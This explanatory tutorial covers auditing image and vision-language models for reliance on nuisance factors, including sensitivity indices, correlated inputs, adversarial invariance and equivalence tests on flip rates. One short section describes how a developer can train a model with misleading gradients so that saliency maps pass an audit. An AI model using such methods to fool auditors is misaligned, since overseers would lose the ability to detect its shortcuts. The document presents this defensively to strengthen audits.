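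Auditors who don't know which subgroups to examine can use software that searches for groups of images on which a model does badly, but the results may be hard to interpret. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) cites an experiment in which as few as one in seven images in the proposed groups belonged to the true weak subgroup. Starting with known groups, such as departments or age bands, is more reliable.

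### Gradients trained to mislead

A developer who wants a model to pass an audit can train it to have misleading gradients while keeping its predictions almost the same. This is possible because a network's logit gradients can change while its probabilities stay the same, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed. A saliency map that shows no response to a hospital tag is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the tag if the developer had a reason to produce such a map.

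An auditor can test whether the model depends on a nuisance by changing the nuisance by a realistic amount and comparing the outputs of the model the hospital will use. The auditor should choose the test cases and keep them from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to behave well on just those cases.

### The constant model

A model that gives every patient a fracture probability of 0.3 passes every nuisance test, because its output does not change with the scanner, the tag or the department. But its output is also the same whether or not the patient has a fracture, so the auditor has to measure sensitivity to the intended input as well.

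Sensitivity indices don't show how far the intended input moves the output or whether it moves it in the right direction, so the auditor also needs to measure both, with the size of the change in the output's own units. For a constant model, the indices are undefined because the output variance is zero. For the model $f = 0.01s$, the indices are ideal, with a total index of 1 for the signal and 0 for every nuisance, but a change of one standard deviation in the signal moves the output by only 0.01. The model $f = -s$ has the same indices, although its output falls as the evidence for a fracture grows.

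*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures both sides for models that score how well a caption fits an image. It reports three numbers:

- the average change in the score when a paraphrase replaces the caption;
- the average drop in the score when the caption changes to name the wrong object, colour or number;
- how often the correct caption scores higher than the wrong one.

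A model that gave every caption the same score would show zero sensitivity on all three tests, which is ideal for the paraphrases but useless for the other two. Testing only paraphrases can also make real models look better than they are. *PARC* (2025) found that vision-language models handle simple rephrasing better than changes that alter the expected answer.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues argue that ordinary image classifiers have a milder form of the constant model's fault, which they call excessive invariance. They built a network in which every layer is reversible, so that its final layer contains as many numbers as the original image. For ImageNet, the network uses 1,000 of these numbers as the logits for the 1,000 classes and ignores the others when it classifies. The researchers then combined two photographs:

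1. They ran the first photograph through the network and kept its logits.
2. They ran the second photograph through and kept the numbers that the classifier ignores.
3. They put the two sets together and ran the network backwards to produce a new image.

The new image has exactly the same logits as the first photograph, and therefore the same class probabilities, but to a person it looks like the second. The network's error rate of 29.5% was close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18, so it was not an unusually poor classifier. An ordinary ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards, so the researchers used its gradients to search for images of this kind. They found the same failure, with logits that matched approximately.

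Some invariance is inevitable, because a network that reduces a photograph to 1,000 numbers must give many images the same output. Surprisingly, these images include natural-looking pictures of other classes. The experiment does not show how often a network makes such mistakes on ordinary photographs.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which trains a network to predict the training labels but does not train it to use all the evidence for them. In their altered digits, the added pixel is enough to predict the label, so the network can learn to ignore the digit's shape. A model that relies heavily on a shortcut may therefore show low sensitivity to the intended input.

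Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make the second classifier fail. This pushes the main network to put all the class information into its logits. With the reversible network, the remedy reduced the error rate on digits without the added pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, and on digits with shuffled textures from 73.7% to 60.0%. The network still made many errors because it continued to depend on the planted cues.

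### When robustness goes too far

Training a model to ignore a nuisance can also make it ignore the intended input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this in models trained to keep the same answer when no pixel changes by more than a set limit. This training assumes that changes within the limit never alter the correct answer, which is false if the limit is too large.

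An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that the correct answer changes but the model's answer does not. To make such examples from MNIST digits, the researchers looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the original toward that image, staying within the allowed amount of change. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

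On a scale where pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the algorithm succeeded for 37% of digits with a limit of 0.4, and editing by hand succeeded for 88%. Changing only a small number of pixels, by any amount, succeeded for 55%. When people saw a new digit in the images made this last way, an ordinary network gave the same label as people 80% of the time, while five networks designed to be robust did so only 27% to 58% of the time. For two of the five, these changes exceeded the limits they were designed to withstand.

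A mathematical proof guaranteed that one robust model would keep the correct answer for at least 87% of test digits under any change within the limit of 0.4. On the 100 digits the algorithm altered, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the digits edited by hand. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label is still correct even when the alteration has turned the image into another digit.

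The researchers suggest that such models can still do well on ordinary test images because datasets contain features that are predictive and hard to disturb. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps predict the digit 8, but it would probably be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Training for robustness can encourage this shortcut. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the robust models agree with people more often, but models trained with large limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

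### Later work on the trade-off

Two later studies found that training can reduce the conflict. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a digit classifier to withstand small changes that preserve the label. Its accuracy on images with such changes rose from 0% to 88.9%, but its accuracy on images whose label had changed fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of image gave accuracies of 79.0% and 71.0%, respectively. People had to supply the labels for this training, because the ones from Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm were unreliable. This does not affect the original results, because Tramèr and colleagues used human labels to evaluate their models.

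Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in language. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then attacked it by replacing words with synonyms, which should not change the correct answer, or with an antonym, which usually should. Training for robustness to synonyms reduced the synonym attack's success rate from 37% to 11% but increased the antonym attack's from 57% to 63%. A balanced method, which taught the model to treat synonyms as similar and antonyms as different, gave rates of 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms. Some of the antonym attack's successes may not be errors, because an antonym sometimes leaves the correct answer unchanged.

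Evidence from larger images is mixed on whether adversarial training increases invariance. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) moved one ImageNet photograph step by step toward another, removing at each step the part of the change that would lower the model's confidence in the original class. A picture of a goose could become almost indistinguishable from one of a terrier while a ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with high confidence. Average confidence in the original class across mixtures of a starting image and two such end points was 0.56 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one, which suggests that adversarial training increased invariance. For another architecture, DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the same figure from 0.68 to 0.59.

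The goose that looks like a terrier does not show that the network ignores the difference between geese and terriers in ordinary photographs. The final image differs very little from a real photograph of a terrier, so if the network classifies that photograph correctly, a tiny change is enough to make the network misclassify it. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can show too little sensitivity compared with the goose and too much compared with the terrier.

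### Models that overlook the image

Current vision-language models can also show low sensitivity to the image features they are supposed to use. Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 pairs of images, each containing a normal picture and a copy edited to show an unusual number of some feature. The 16 models they tested averaged 91.6% correct on the normal pictures but only 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although these are majority votes of 25 people, which hide individual mistakes.

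On edited pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers gave the usual number, so the errors were not just bad counting. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on edited ones. This weakness doesn't show up on normal pictures, because counting and remembering both lead to the right answer. The main tests ran with extended reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four of the models raised their accuracy on edited pictures by only 3.8 points on average.

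Models can be more sensitive to some intended inputs than to others. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), models stayed above 80% accuracy when naming the colour of objects shown in unusual colours. An auditor should therefore not assume that a model that responds to colour will also respond to number. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), showing models the original and edited pictures together often improved their answers, but did not consistently stop them from answering from prior knowledge.

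Zhang concludes more broadly from the blurring experiment that the models were not using the visual evidence. Across six models and three sets of questions, blurring the relevant part of the image had almost no effect on the next-word predictions for 40% to 97% of questions. To check that the blur was strong enough, Zhang trained a simple probe on each model's image features. The probe could distinguish blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy on a set of questions where blurring had little effect.

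A blur can be detectable and still leave enough evidence to answer the question. A blurred chair may still look like a chair, and the rest of the room may suggest that one is there. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered about 90% of the fifth with the lowest measured sensitivity. Low sensitivity to the edited pictures in *CounterCount* is stronger evidence of a fault because the edits change the correct answer, so a model that uses the image should change its answer too.

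### Matching symptoms to checks

The table also covers interactions, saturation and separated data.

| Cause | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of variance | The total index is small, but many outputs lie near the threshold | Count the decisions that change when the nuisance changes |
| Rare artifact | The average change is small, but a few changes are very large | Add the artifact to ordinary cases |
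| Redundant cues | Deleting any one cue changes nothing | Delete all the cues, then restore them one at a time |
| Nuisance never varied | Sensitivity is exactly zero, and the nuisance has one value overall or within each class | List the values in the audit data and supply the missing ones |
| Output hides the effect | Decisions stay the same while probabilities move, or the reverse | Compare raw scores, probabilities and decisions |
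| Average hides a subgroup | Most changes are near zero, but one kind of case has large ones | Measure each subgroup separately |
| Gradients trained to mislead | Gradients are small, but replacing the nuisance changes the output | Test realistic changes on the model in use |
| Interaction | The first-order index is zero, but the total index is not | Use the total index |
| Saturation | Gradients are tiny, and probabilities are close to 0 or 1 | Make a larger change, or differentiate the logit |
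| Separated data | The DGSM is near zero, and the nuisance has gaps between its values | Swap one observed value for another |
| Constant or nearly constant model | The output hardly responds to anything | Change the intended input and confirm that the output moves far enough in the right direction |

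## What happens when the intended input and the nuisance are correlated?

Sobol' designed his indices for independent inputs, but a shortcut is rarely independent of the intended input. Both predict the label, so they tend to be correlated in the training data. In the New York hip radiographs, the hospital variables were closely associated with fractures, and therefore with the visible signs of fracture. The auditor has to distinguish between two inputs that carry much of the same information.

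### Two models and a correlated pair of inputs

Let the signal $s$ and the scanner setting $n$ be standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. Among patients with the same $s$, the scanner setting has mean $\rho s$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. Suppose a signal-only model outputs $s$ and a scanner-only model outputs $n$. At $\rho = 0.99$, their outputs have a correlation of 0.99, so ordinary test data will barely distinguish them. But the scanner-only model will fail wherever fractures and scanner settings are no longer correlated.

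The first-order index gives a false alarm for the signal-only model. The model's average output at scanner setting $n$ is $E[s \mid n] = \rho n$, which has variance $\rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the scanner setting therefore has a first-order index of 0.81, even though the model does not use it.

When the signal and the scanner are correlated, the variances of the terms in the decomposition behind the index no longer add up to the output's variance. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, work out these terms for linear models of two correlated normal inputs. For the signal-only model, the usual formulas give a main effect of $s$ for the signal, a main effect of $\rho n$ for the scanner, and an "interaction" of $-\rho n$. The last two cancel, so the terms still add up to $s$, but at $\rho = 0.9$ their variances add up to 2.62, while the output's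 variance is 1.

The total index has a different problem, because Jansen's procedure can make its fresh draw in two ways when the inputs are correlated. Marginal resampling draws $n$ from its overall distribution, while conditional resampling draws $n$ from its distribution among patients with the same $s$.

In the scanner-only model, marginal resampling gives two independent values of $n$, and half their mean squared difference is 1. Under conditional resampling, both values equal $\rho s$ plus independent noise with variance $1-\rho^2$. The common part $\rho s$ cancels in the difference, leaving an index of $1-\rho^2$, or about 0.02 at $\rho = 0.99$. The table gives the values for the scanner setting, including its Shapley effect, which is its share of the variance under a rule explained below.

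| Measure for $n$ | Signal-only, $\rho = 0.9$ | Scanner-only, $\rho = 0.9$ | Signal-only, $\rho = 0.99$ | Scanner-only, $\rho = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.81 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Shapley effect | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Total index, conditional | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Total index, marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DGSM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An auditor who used the conditional total index with a tolerance of 5% would pass a model that uses only the scanner. The marginal total index and the DGSM lead to the right decision on both models. The DGSM does so because a partial derivative holds the other inputs fixed, whatever their correlation.

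The group test needs care for the same reason. When inputs are correlated, the group index of the nuisances must be computed by conditional resampling to equal 1 minus the first-order index of the intended inputs. At $\rho = 0.99$, the signal has a first-order index of 0.98 in the scanner-only model, so an auditor could correctly report that the intended input explains 98% of the output variance even though the model ignores that input.

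### Losing the zero-independence property

Hahn and colleagues note that the conditional total index loses the zero-independence property when inputs are dependent, while the marginal version keeps it. The clearest case is an input that the others determine completely. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ on data where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$. Redrawing $x_1$ conditional on $x_2$ always returns the same value, so the output never changes and the index for $x_1$ is zero, as is the index for $x_2$. Yet raising $x_1$ from 0 to 2 while holding $x_2$ at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

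They also prove that a conditional test reliably detects functional dependence under certain conditions, one of which is that the input still varies once all the other inputs are known. Huang and Joseph omit this condition when they state that the total index is zero if and only if the model does not include the input.

With normal inputs, the condition holds for every $\rho$ below 1, so the index of the scanner-only model stays above zero, but at $\rho = 0.999$ it is only 0.002, too small to be much help. The condition can fail for a hospital tag. If every fracture in the data carries the tag and no other radiograph does, a conditional redraw never removes the tag from a fracture, and a model that uses only the tag gets an index of zero.

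Marginal resampling would put the tag on intact hips and take it off broken ones. In general, it pairs every value of the nuisance with every setting of the other inputs, as if the inputs were independent, so the index keeps the zero-independence property.

When the inputs are correlated, the marginal index can no longer be read as a share of variance. Suppose a model outputs $s - n$, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho = 0.9$. The inputs mostly cancel, so the output variance is only 0.2, but redrawing $n$ on its own removes the cancellation and gives an index of 5. The auditor should instead report the typical change in the output when $n$ is redrawn, here about 1.4, alongside the output's usual standard deviation of 0.45.

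### Marginal resampling as an intervention

Machine-learning practitioners face the same choice when they compute permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. They shuffle one column of the test data and record how much the model's loss rises. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, for squared loss and a model that predicts perfectly, this rise is twice the total index before it is divided by the output variance. Shuffling the column freely gives the marginal version of the index, and drawing new values conditionally on the other inputs gives the conditional version.

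Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers entered into the program. The real features may cause one another in ways nobody understands, but the program's inputs cause only its output. To learn what one input does, the analyst sets it by hand and leaves the others unchanged. This breaks its link with the other inputs but preserves the links among them, as marginal resampling does. The argument doesn't depend on why fractures and scanners are correlated.

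One example is a model that outputs $x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. Shapley values explain a single prediction by averaging over the inputs left out. If the analyst averages conditionally, the unused $x_2$ receives 0.25 when both inputs are 1, the same as $x_1$. It receives 0 if the analyst averages marginally. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) makes the related point that conditional contributions combine an input's direct effect with effects that pass through correlated inputs.

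Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these are weaker evidence. They used linear models, including 1,000 trained on randomly chosen measurements from a smartphone-motion dataset, and took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the input's difference from its mean. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals that quantity by definition, so this result was guaranteed. Linear models also avoid the main objection to marginal resampling, because they follow the same linear formula where there are no data.

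### Impossible inputs

Hooker and Mentch (2019) object in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that marginal resampling tests the model on inputs unlike any it was trained on. For example, if a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. The model's output for these cases depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

To show the effect, they simulated an outcome equal to $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second input, $x_2$, did not affect the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 cases at a time. Where there were data, the forests responded mainly to $x_1$. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, the predictions changed with both. A tree's prediction in an empty corner is the average outcome of training cases from one end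 of the data or the other, depending on which input it happened to split on. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many cases into those corners, so $x_2$ appears important.

In a larger simulation with ten inputs, forests and neural networks ranked two correlated inputs above three others with the same true coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Plain linear models ranked the inputs correctly.

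The marginal test's answer about the forest in the first simulation was correct. The forest's output does change with $x_2$ in the empty corners, so it functionally depends on $x_2$. But it would be a mistake to conclude that $x_2$ influences the outcome, or that the forest relies on it much for the cases it will normally see.

The size of the distortion varies widely between models. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise products to a standard dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods. A free shuffle gave a zoning variable an importance of about 220, and even half of that exceeds the variance of the house prices, which is 84. Restricting the shuffle to plausible values reduced the importance to 0.72. To explain the prediction for one house, SHAP used artificial inputs for which the model predicted prices as low as −1,000, although the house's actual value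 was 8.8. The effect was much smaller for a random forest, and small overall for a neural network. *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2023) also found that explanation methods misrepresent correlated features, but its experiments suggest that neglecting interactions does more harm.

### Missing combinations and the cost of avoiding them

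For a nuisance check, it matters whether a combination is impossible, such as a pregnant man, or merely missing from the data. The training data may contain no patient with a broken hip who was X-rayed on the outpatient scanner, but such a patient may arrive on the day the emergency scanner breaks down. The extrapolation objection applies to both cases, but the auditor most needs to test the second, because a shortcut causes harm when the usual correlation fails.

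The auditor can therefore redraw the nuisance marginally and discard combinations that could not occur. The result is no longer the standard marginal index, but any pair of realistic inputs that differ only in the nuisance and give different outputs still proves functional dependence. It also helps to compare the model's outputs before and after resampling, because a long tail of absurd predictions, like the house prices, means that a few extrapolated cases may account for most of the index.

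Conditional resampling has costs of its own, because it requires a second model to predict the nuisance from everything else. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Convert each input to a normal score according to its rank.
2. Predict the score of the input under test from the scores of the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
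4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

They prove that the new values have the right distribution if the inputs have a Gaussian copula, which real data may not have. Their alternative method uses synthetic copies of the inputs, known as knockoffs. It gave the zoning variable an importance of 54, about 75 times the first method's figure. The measured importance can evidently depend heavily on how the analyst decides which new values are plausible.

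Even a perfect conditional method makes correlated inputs look less important. In a version of the ten-input simulation where the true function is known, the coefficient of $x_1$ is fixed at 1. Its conditional importance is 0.167 when the inputs are independent, but 0.033 when $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_2$.

Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing an input, training a new model and measuring the loss of accuracy. This avoids extrapolation, but the new model can use a correlated input in place of the missing one. Raskutti and colleagues tested the method on simulated data where the outcome depended equally on both members of several highly correlated pairs. Dropping one member hardly reduced accuracy, and the scores of the relevant inputs could not be distinguished from those of irrelevant ones. Permutation importance and integrated gradients detected both members.

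These disagreements mostly disappear once the auditor specifies what the index is for. The first-order index measures how well the scanner alone predicts the model's output. The conditional total index measures how much of the output the other inputs cannot predict, so a developer can use it to see how much a replacement model would lose without the scanner. The marginal total index measures how much the output would change if only the scanner setting changed. Only this last index tests whether the model functionally depends on the scanner.

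The conditional index is still worth computing. If the marginal index is 1 and the conditional index is 0.02, the model depends on the scanner, but its output will be almost the same as that of a model based on the signal as long as the present correlation lasts. The auditor then knows that good results at this hospital offer little assurance about results at another.

### Shapley effects

Some statisticians want shares of variance that still add up when inputs are correlated. Earlier attempts to extend the ANOVA decomposition required conditions that fail even for correlated normal variables, and could give an input negative importance. Owen and Prieur note that an input that doesn't affect the function's output would then rank above one that does. In 2016, Song and colleagues recommended the global Shapley value instead, calling it the Shapley effect.

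To compute it, the analyst adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each increases the share of output variance that the inputs so far can explain. An input's Shapley effect is its average increase over every possible order. With two inputs there are only two orders. If $n$ comes first, it adds its first-order index. If it comes second, it adds its conditional total index. The Shapley effect is the average of the two:

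$$\phi_n = \frac{S_n + T_n^{\text{cond}}}{2}$$

For the signal-only model this is $(\rho^2 + 0)/2 = \rho^2/2$, and for the scanner-only model it is $(1 + 1 - \rho^2)/2 = 1 - \rho^2/2$.

Shapley effects are never negative, and they sum to the output's variance even when inputs are correlated. They exist for any joint distribution of the inputs as long as the output has finite variance, even when some input combinations never occur. Unlike the DGSM, they stay the same if the analyst replaces a measurement with its logarithm or percentile.

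The weakness of Shapley effects as a nuisance check is that they attribute output variance to inputs the model never reads. At $\rho = 0.99$, the scanner setting has a Shapley effect of 0.49 if the model ignores it and 0.51 if the model uses nothing else. When each of two inputs determines the other, their Shapley effects are equal whatever the model does with them. Owen and Prieur show this with the function $10^6 x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is always a million times $x_2$. They consider the equal split reasonable because, on such data, either input alone determines the function's value. That is sensible for deciding which of two measurements is informative, but it hides whether the model reads the bone or a tag.

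The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs, because an exact answer requires the explained variance for every nonempty set of them. Song and colleagues use random sampling to approximate the answer.

### Suppressor variables

A model sometimes should respond to an input that does not predict the label by itself, because that input helps the model remove noise from another input. Such an input is called a suppressor variable.

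Suppose the true sign of a fracture is $y$, and the scanner adds an unwanted brightness $b$ to the whole radiograph. The model receives a reading from the bone, $m = y + b$, and a reading from a blank corner of the image, $k = b$. Let $y$ and $b$ be independent standard normal variables. The corner says nothing about fractures, but the best model subtracts it:

$$f = m - k = y$$

This model makes no errors, but a sensitivity analysis of the corner makes it look bad. The marginal total index of $k$ is 1, as high as for a model that reads only the scanner, and the conditional total index is 0.5. Only the first-order index is 0. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, the corner is marginally irrelevant to the label but relevant conditionally on the bone reading.

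Training the model to ignore the corner would make it worse. The best prediction from the bone reading alone is $m/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 0 for $m - k$. The $m/2$ model passes the corner test, but its output rises by 0.5 for each unit of scanner brightness, whereas the output of $m - k$ does not change with scanner brightness.

The nuisance is the scanner's brightness, which changes both readings together, so treating the corner reading as the nuisance is a mistake. The auditor should therefore brighten the whole image, and the slope of $f$ in that direction is $1 - 1 = 0$. Changing only the corner correctly shows that the model uses the corner, but it creates a radiograph that the scanner would not produce.

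A single input can be both a suppressor and a shortcut. If the brighter scanner is in the emergency department, where patients have more fractures, a model could learn to subtract the corner reading as a correction and also add 0.3 times that reading as a predictor of fracture. The resulting model, $f = m - 0.7k$, has a slope of $-0.7$ for the corner. This is smaller in size than the perfect model's $-1$, so an auditor who changes only the corner would judge the model with the shortcut to be safer than the perfect one. Brightening the whole image gives a slope of 0.3 and reveals the shortcut.

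## How many tests make a near-zero sensitivity count as evidence?

An auditor who chooses the right measure and changes the right factor can still miss a real effect if the audit is too small. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a medical trial with this problem. The researchers enrolled 100 patients even though a calculation had shown they needed 1,800, so the trial had a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. They concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

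The same mistake is easy to make when comparing scanners. *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* tested a model that outlines diseased areas in CT scans. The model's median Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.829 for GE scanners, 0.832 for Siemens and 0.850 for Philips. The p-value was 0.617, so differences this large would be common even if the make of scanner had no effect. But a p-value does not show how large an effect the test could have missed. The researchers rightly call the result preliminary, because the groups were small.

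### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor changes the scanner setting in $N$ radiographs and none of the model's decisions flips. If the true flip rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no flips is $(1-p)^N$. The auditor wants the largest $p$ for which this probability is still 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If $N$ tests produce no flips, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about $3/N$, because at any higher rate more than 95% of audits would have found at least one flip. The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. With no flips, 30 tests support only the claim that the rate is below 10%, while 300 tests support a limit of 1% and 3,000 tests a limit of 0.1%.

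Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied this rule to keyhole surgery. They collected published series of operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

A single flip proves that a deterministic model depends on the scanner, but the flip rate may still be low enough to accept. With one flip, the upper limit on that rate is about $4.7/N$, and with two it is about $6.3/N$.

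The tests must be independent. Ten radiographs of the same hip may count as little more than one test, so 300 radiographs from 30 patients could support a limit closer to 10% than 1%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor sampled. A rare artifact could change the decision on every radiograph where it appears and still leave the overall rate of changed decisions below 1%, so the auditor should test the artifact by adding it to 300 ordinary radiographs.

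*Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* is a protocol for testing a model that reads prostate biopsies, and it includes a real flip test. The researchers have 287 slides scanned on five machines, and they plan to report how often the model's predictions disagree for each pair of machines. If the predictions for a pair never disagreed on these slides, the underlying disagreement rate would be below about 1%, provided the slides came from different patients.

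### The standard error of an index

Jansen's estimator averages squared changes in the output, so its standard error depends on how much those squares vary. If we treat the output variance $V$ as known and write $D$ for the change in one pair, the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{2V}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D^2)}{N}}.$$

In the running example, $f = s + 0.5\,n\,c$, redrawing the scanner setting changes the output by $D = 0.5\,c\,(n'-n)$. The average of $D^2$ is 0.5 and the average of $D^4$ is 2.25, so $\mathrm{Var}(D^2) = 2.25 - 0.5^2 = 2$. With $V = 1.25$ and $N$ pairs, the standard error of the total index is $\sqrt{0.32/N}$. For the index of 0.2, 100 pairs give a standard error of about 0.057 and an approximate 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.31. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.018 and the interval narrows to 0.16 to 0.24.

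In practice, the auditor also has to estimate the output variance. *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices* (Azzini, Mara and Rosati, 2020) gives a formula that accounts for this. With it, the two errors in the running example rise only slightly, to 0.060 and 0.019.

A smaller index doesn't necessarily take more pairs to estimate. If we reduce the 0.5 in the running example, the index and its standard error shrink together, so the standard error stays at $\sqrt{8/N}$ times the index. Estimation is harder when a few patients account for the whole effect. In the earlier model where the scanner matters only for the 1% of patients with metal implants, the total index is 0.04. With 1,000 pairs, its standard error is 0.021, more than half the index.

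With only 100 pairs, the sample could easily include nobody with an implant. The estimated index and its sample standard error would then both be zero, so the result would look perfectly precise even though the audit had missed the effect. The rule of three instead gives an upper confidence bound of about 3% on the share of patients for whom the model's output depends on the scanner. If the output is a probability, no change can exceed 1, so half the mean squared change is also bounded, by $1.5/N$. This second bound doesn't apply to a raw score, because its changes have no such limit.

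Estimates of the first-order index can be less reliable. Azzini and colleagues added 100 to every output of the Ishigami function, whose variance is about 14. Adding a constant does not change the true indices, but it made the standard first-order estimator much noisier. Jansen's estimator was unaffected because it uses only differences between outputs. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) also found that the classic pick-freeze estimator, which compares runs that share one input, performs poorly when the index is small. The paper recommends that estimator only for indices above about 0.4, so it is of little use for checking whether a nuisance input's index is near zero.

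### Testing whether an effect is small enough

*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test on a sample can confirm that an effect is exactly zero. Equivalence testing instead checks whether the effect is too small to matter. Before running the audit, the auditor sets the largest acceptable sensitivity, called the margin. A nuisance variable passes only if the whole confidence interval for the model's sensitivity to it lies below the margin.

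Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual equivalence test, which checks for effects that are too large in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% interval lies between a lower and an upper margin. A flip rate or a total index cannot be negative, so the auditor needs only the upper margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that a single one-sided test is enough in such cases. For an index, if the sample is large enough for the normal approximation, the auditor can check that the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin.

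With a margin of 1% for the flip rate, four audits might end like this:

| Flips | 95% upper limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | Inconclusive |
| 0 of 300 | 0.99% | Within the margin |
| 2 of 1,000 | 0.6% | The model depends on the nuisance, but within the margin |
| 20 of 1,000 | 2.9% | Above the margin, since the 95% lower limit is 1.3% |

The third result is much better evidence than the first that the nuisance is harmless, but an auditor who looked only for flips would prefer the first.

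An audit that allows no flips is also likely to fail good models. A model with a true flip rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of completing 300 tests without a flip. With 1,000 tests, the auditor can allow up to four flips while keeping the upper limit below 1%, and the same model would pass about 95% of the time. The auditor has to fix the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval falls below the margin would give a bad model repeated chances to pass.

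### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on the harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose a hospital X-rays 10,000 hips a year and will accept at most five missed fractures a year because of the scanner. If radiologists check the model's decisions, perhaps one flip in ten leads to a missed fracture. The hospital can then accept 50 flips a year, a rate of 0.5%, and the auditor needs 600 tests without a flip. If nobody checks the decisions and half the flips lead to missed fractures, the acceptable rate is 0.1%, and the auditor needs 3,000 such tests. Flips that cause unnecessary treatment may do less harm, so they can have a separate margin.

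*Validation of a novel 3D-printed anthropomorphic pediatric abdomen phantom using photon-counting CT* based its margin on clinical thresholds. The researchers wanted to show that a printed model of a child's abdomen gave the same CT readings as the patient. Doctors identify certain lesions by differences of 10 to 16 Hounsfield units, which measure CT density, and readings from different scanners can differ by 7 units or more. The researchers chose a margin of 6 units, below both figures.

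When there is no practical or theoretical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. This may be reasonable for exploratory psychology, but it is a poor rule for a safety audit, because an auditor with a smaller budget would get a more lenient margin.

A margin for flips is usually easier to justify than one for an index, because a model with a tiny index can still have too many flips, as the earlier linear model did.

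### Correcting for many nuisances

If the auditor tests twenty nuisances, the right correction for multiple testing depends on the intended claim. The claim "all twenty are within the margin" needs no correction if each nuisance must pass its own test at the 5% level. If even one nuisance is above its margin, the claim is false, but the auditor makes it only if that nuisance passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* calls this an intersection-union test. Drug regulators use the same logic. A generic drug often has to match the original in both total exposure and peak concentration (Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues, 2025, *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*).

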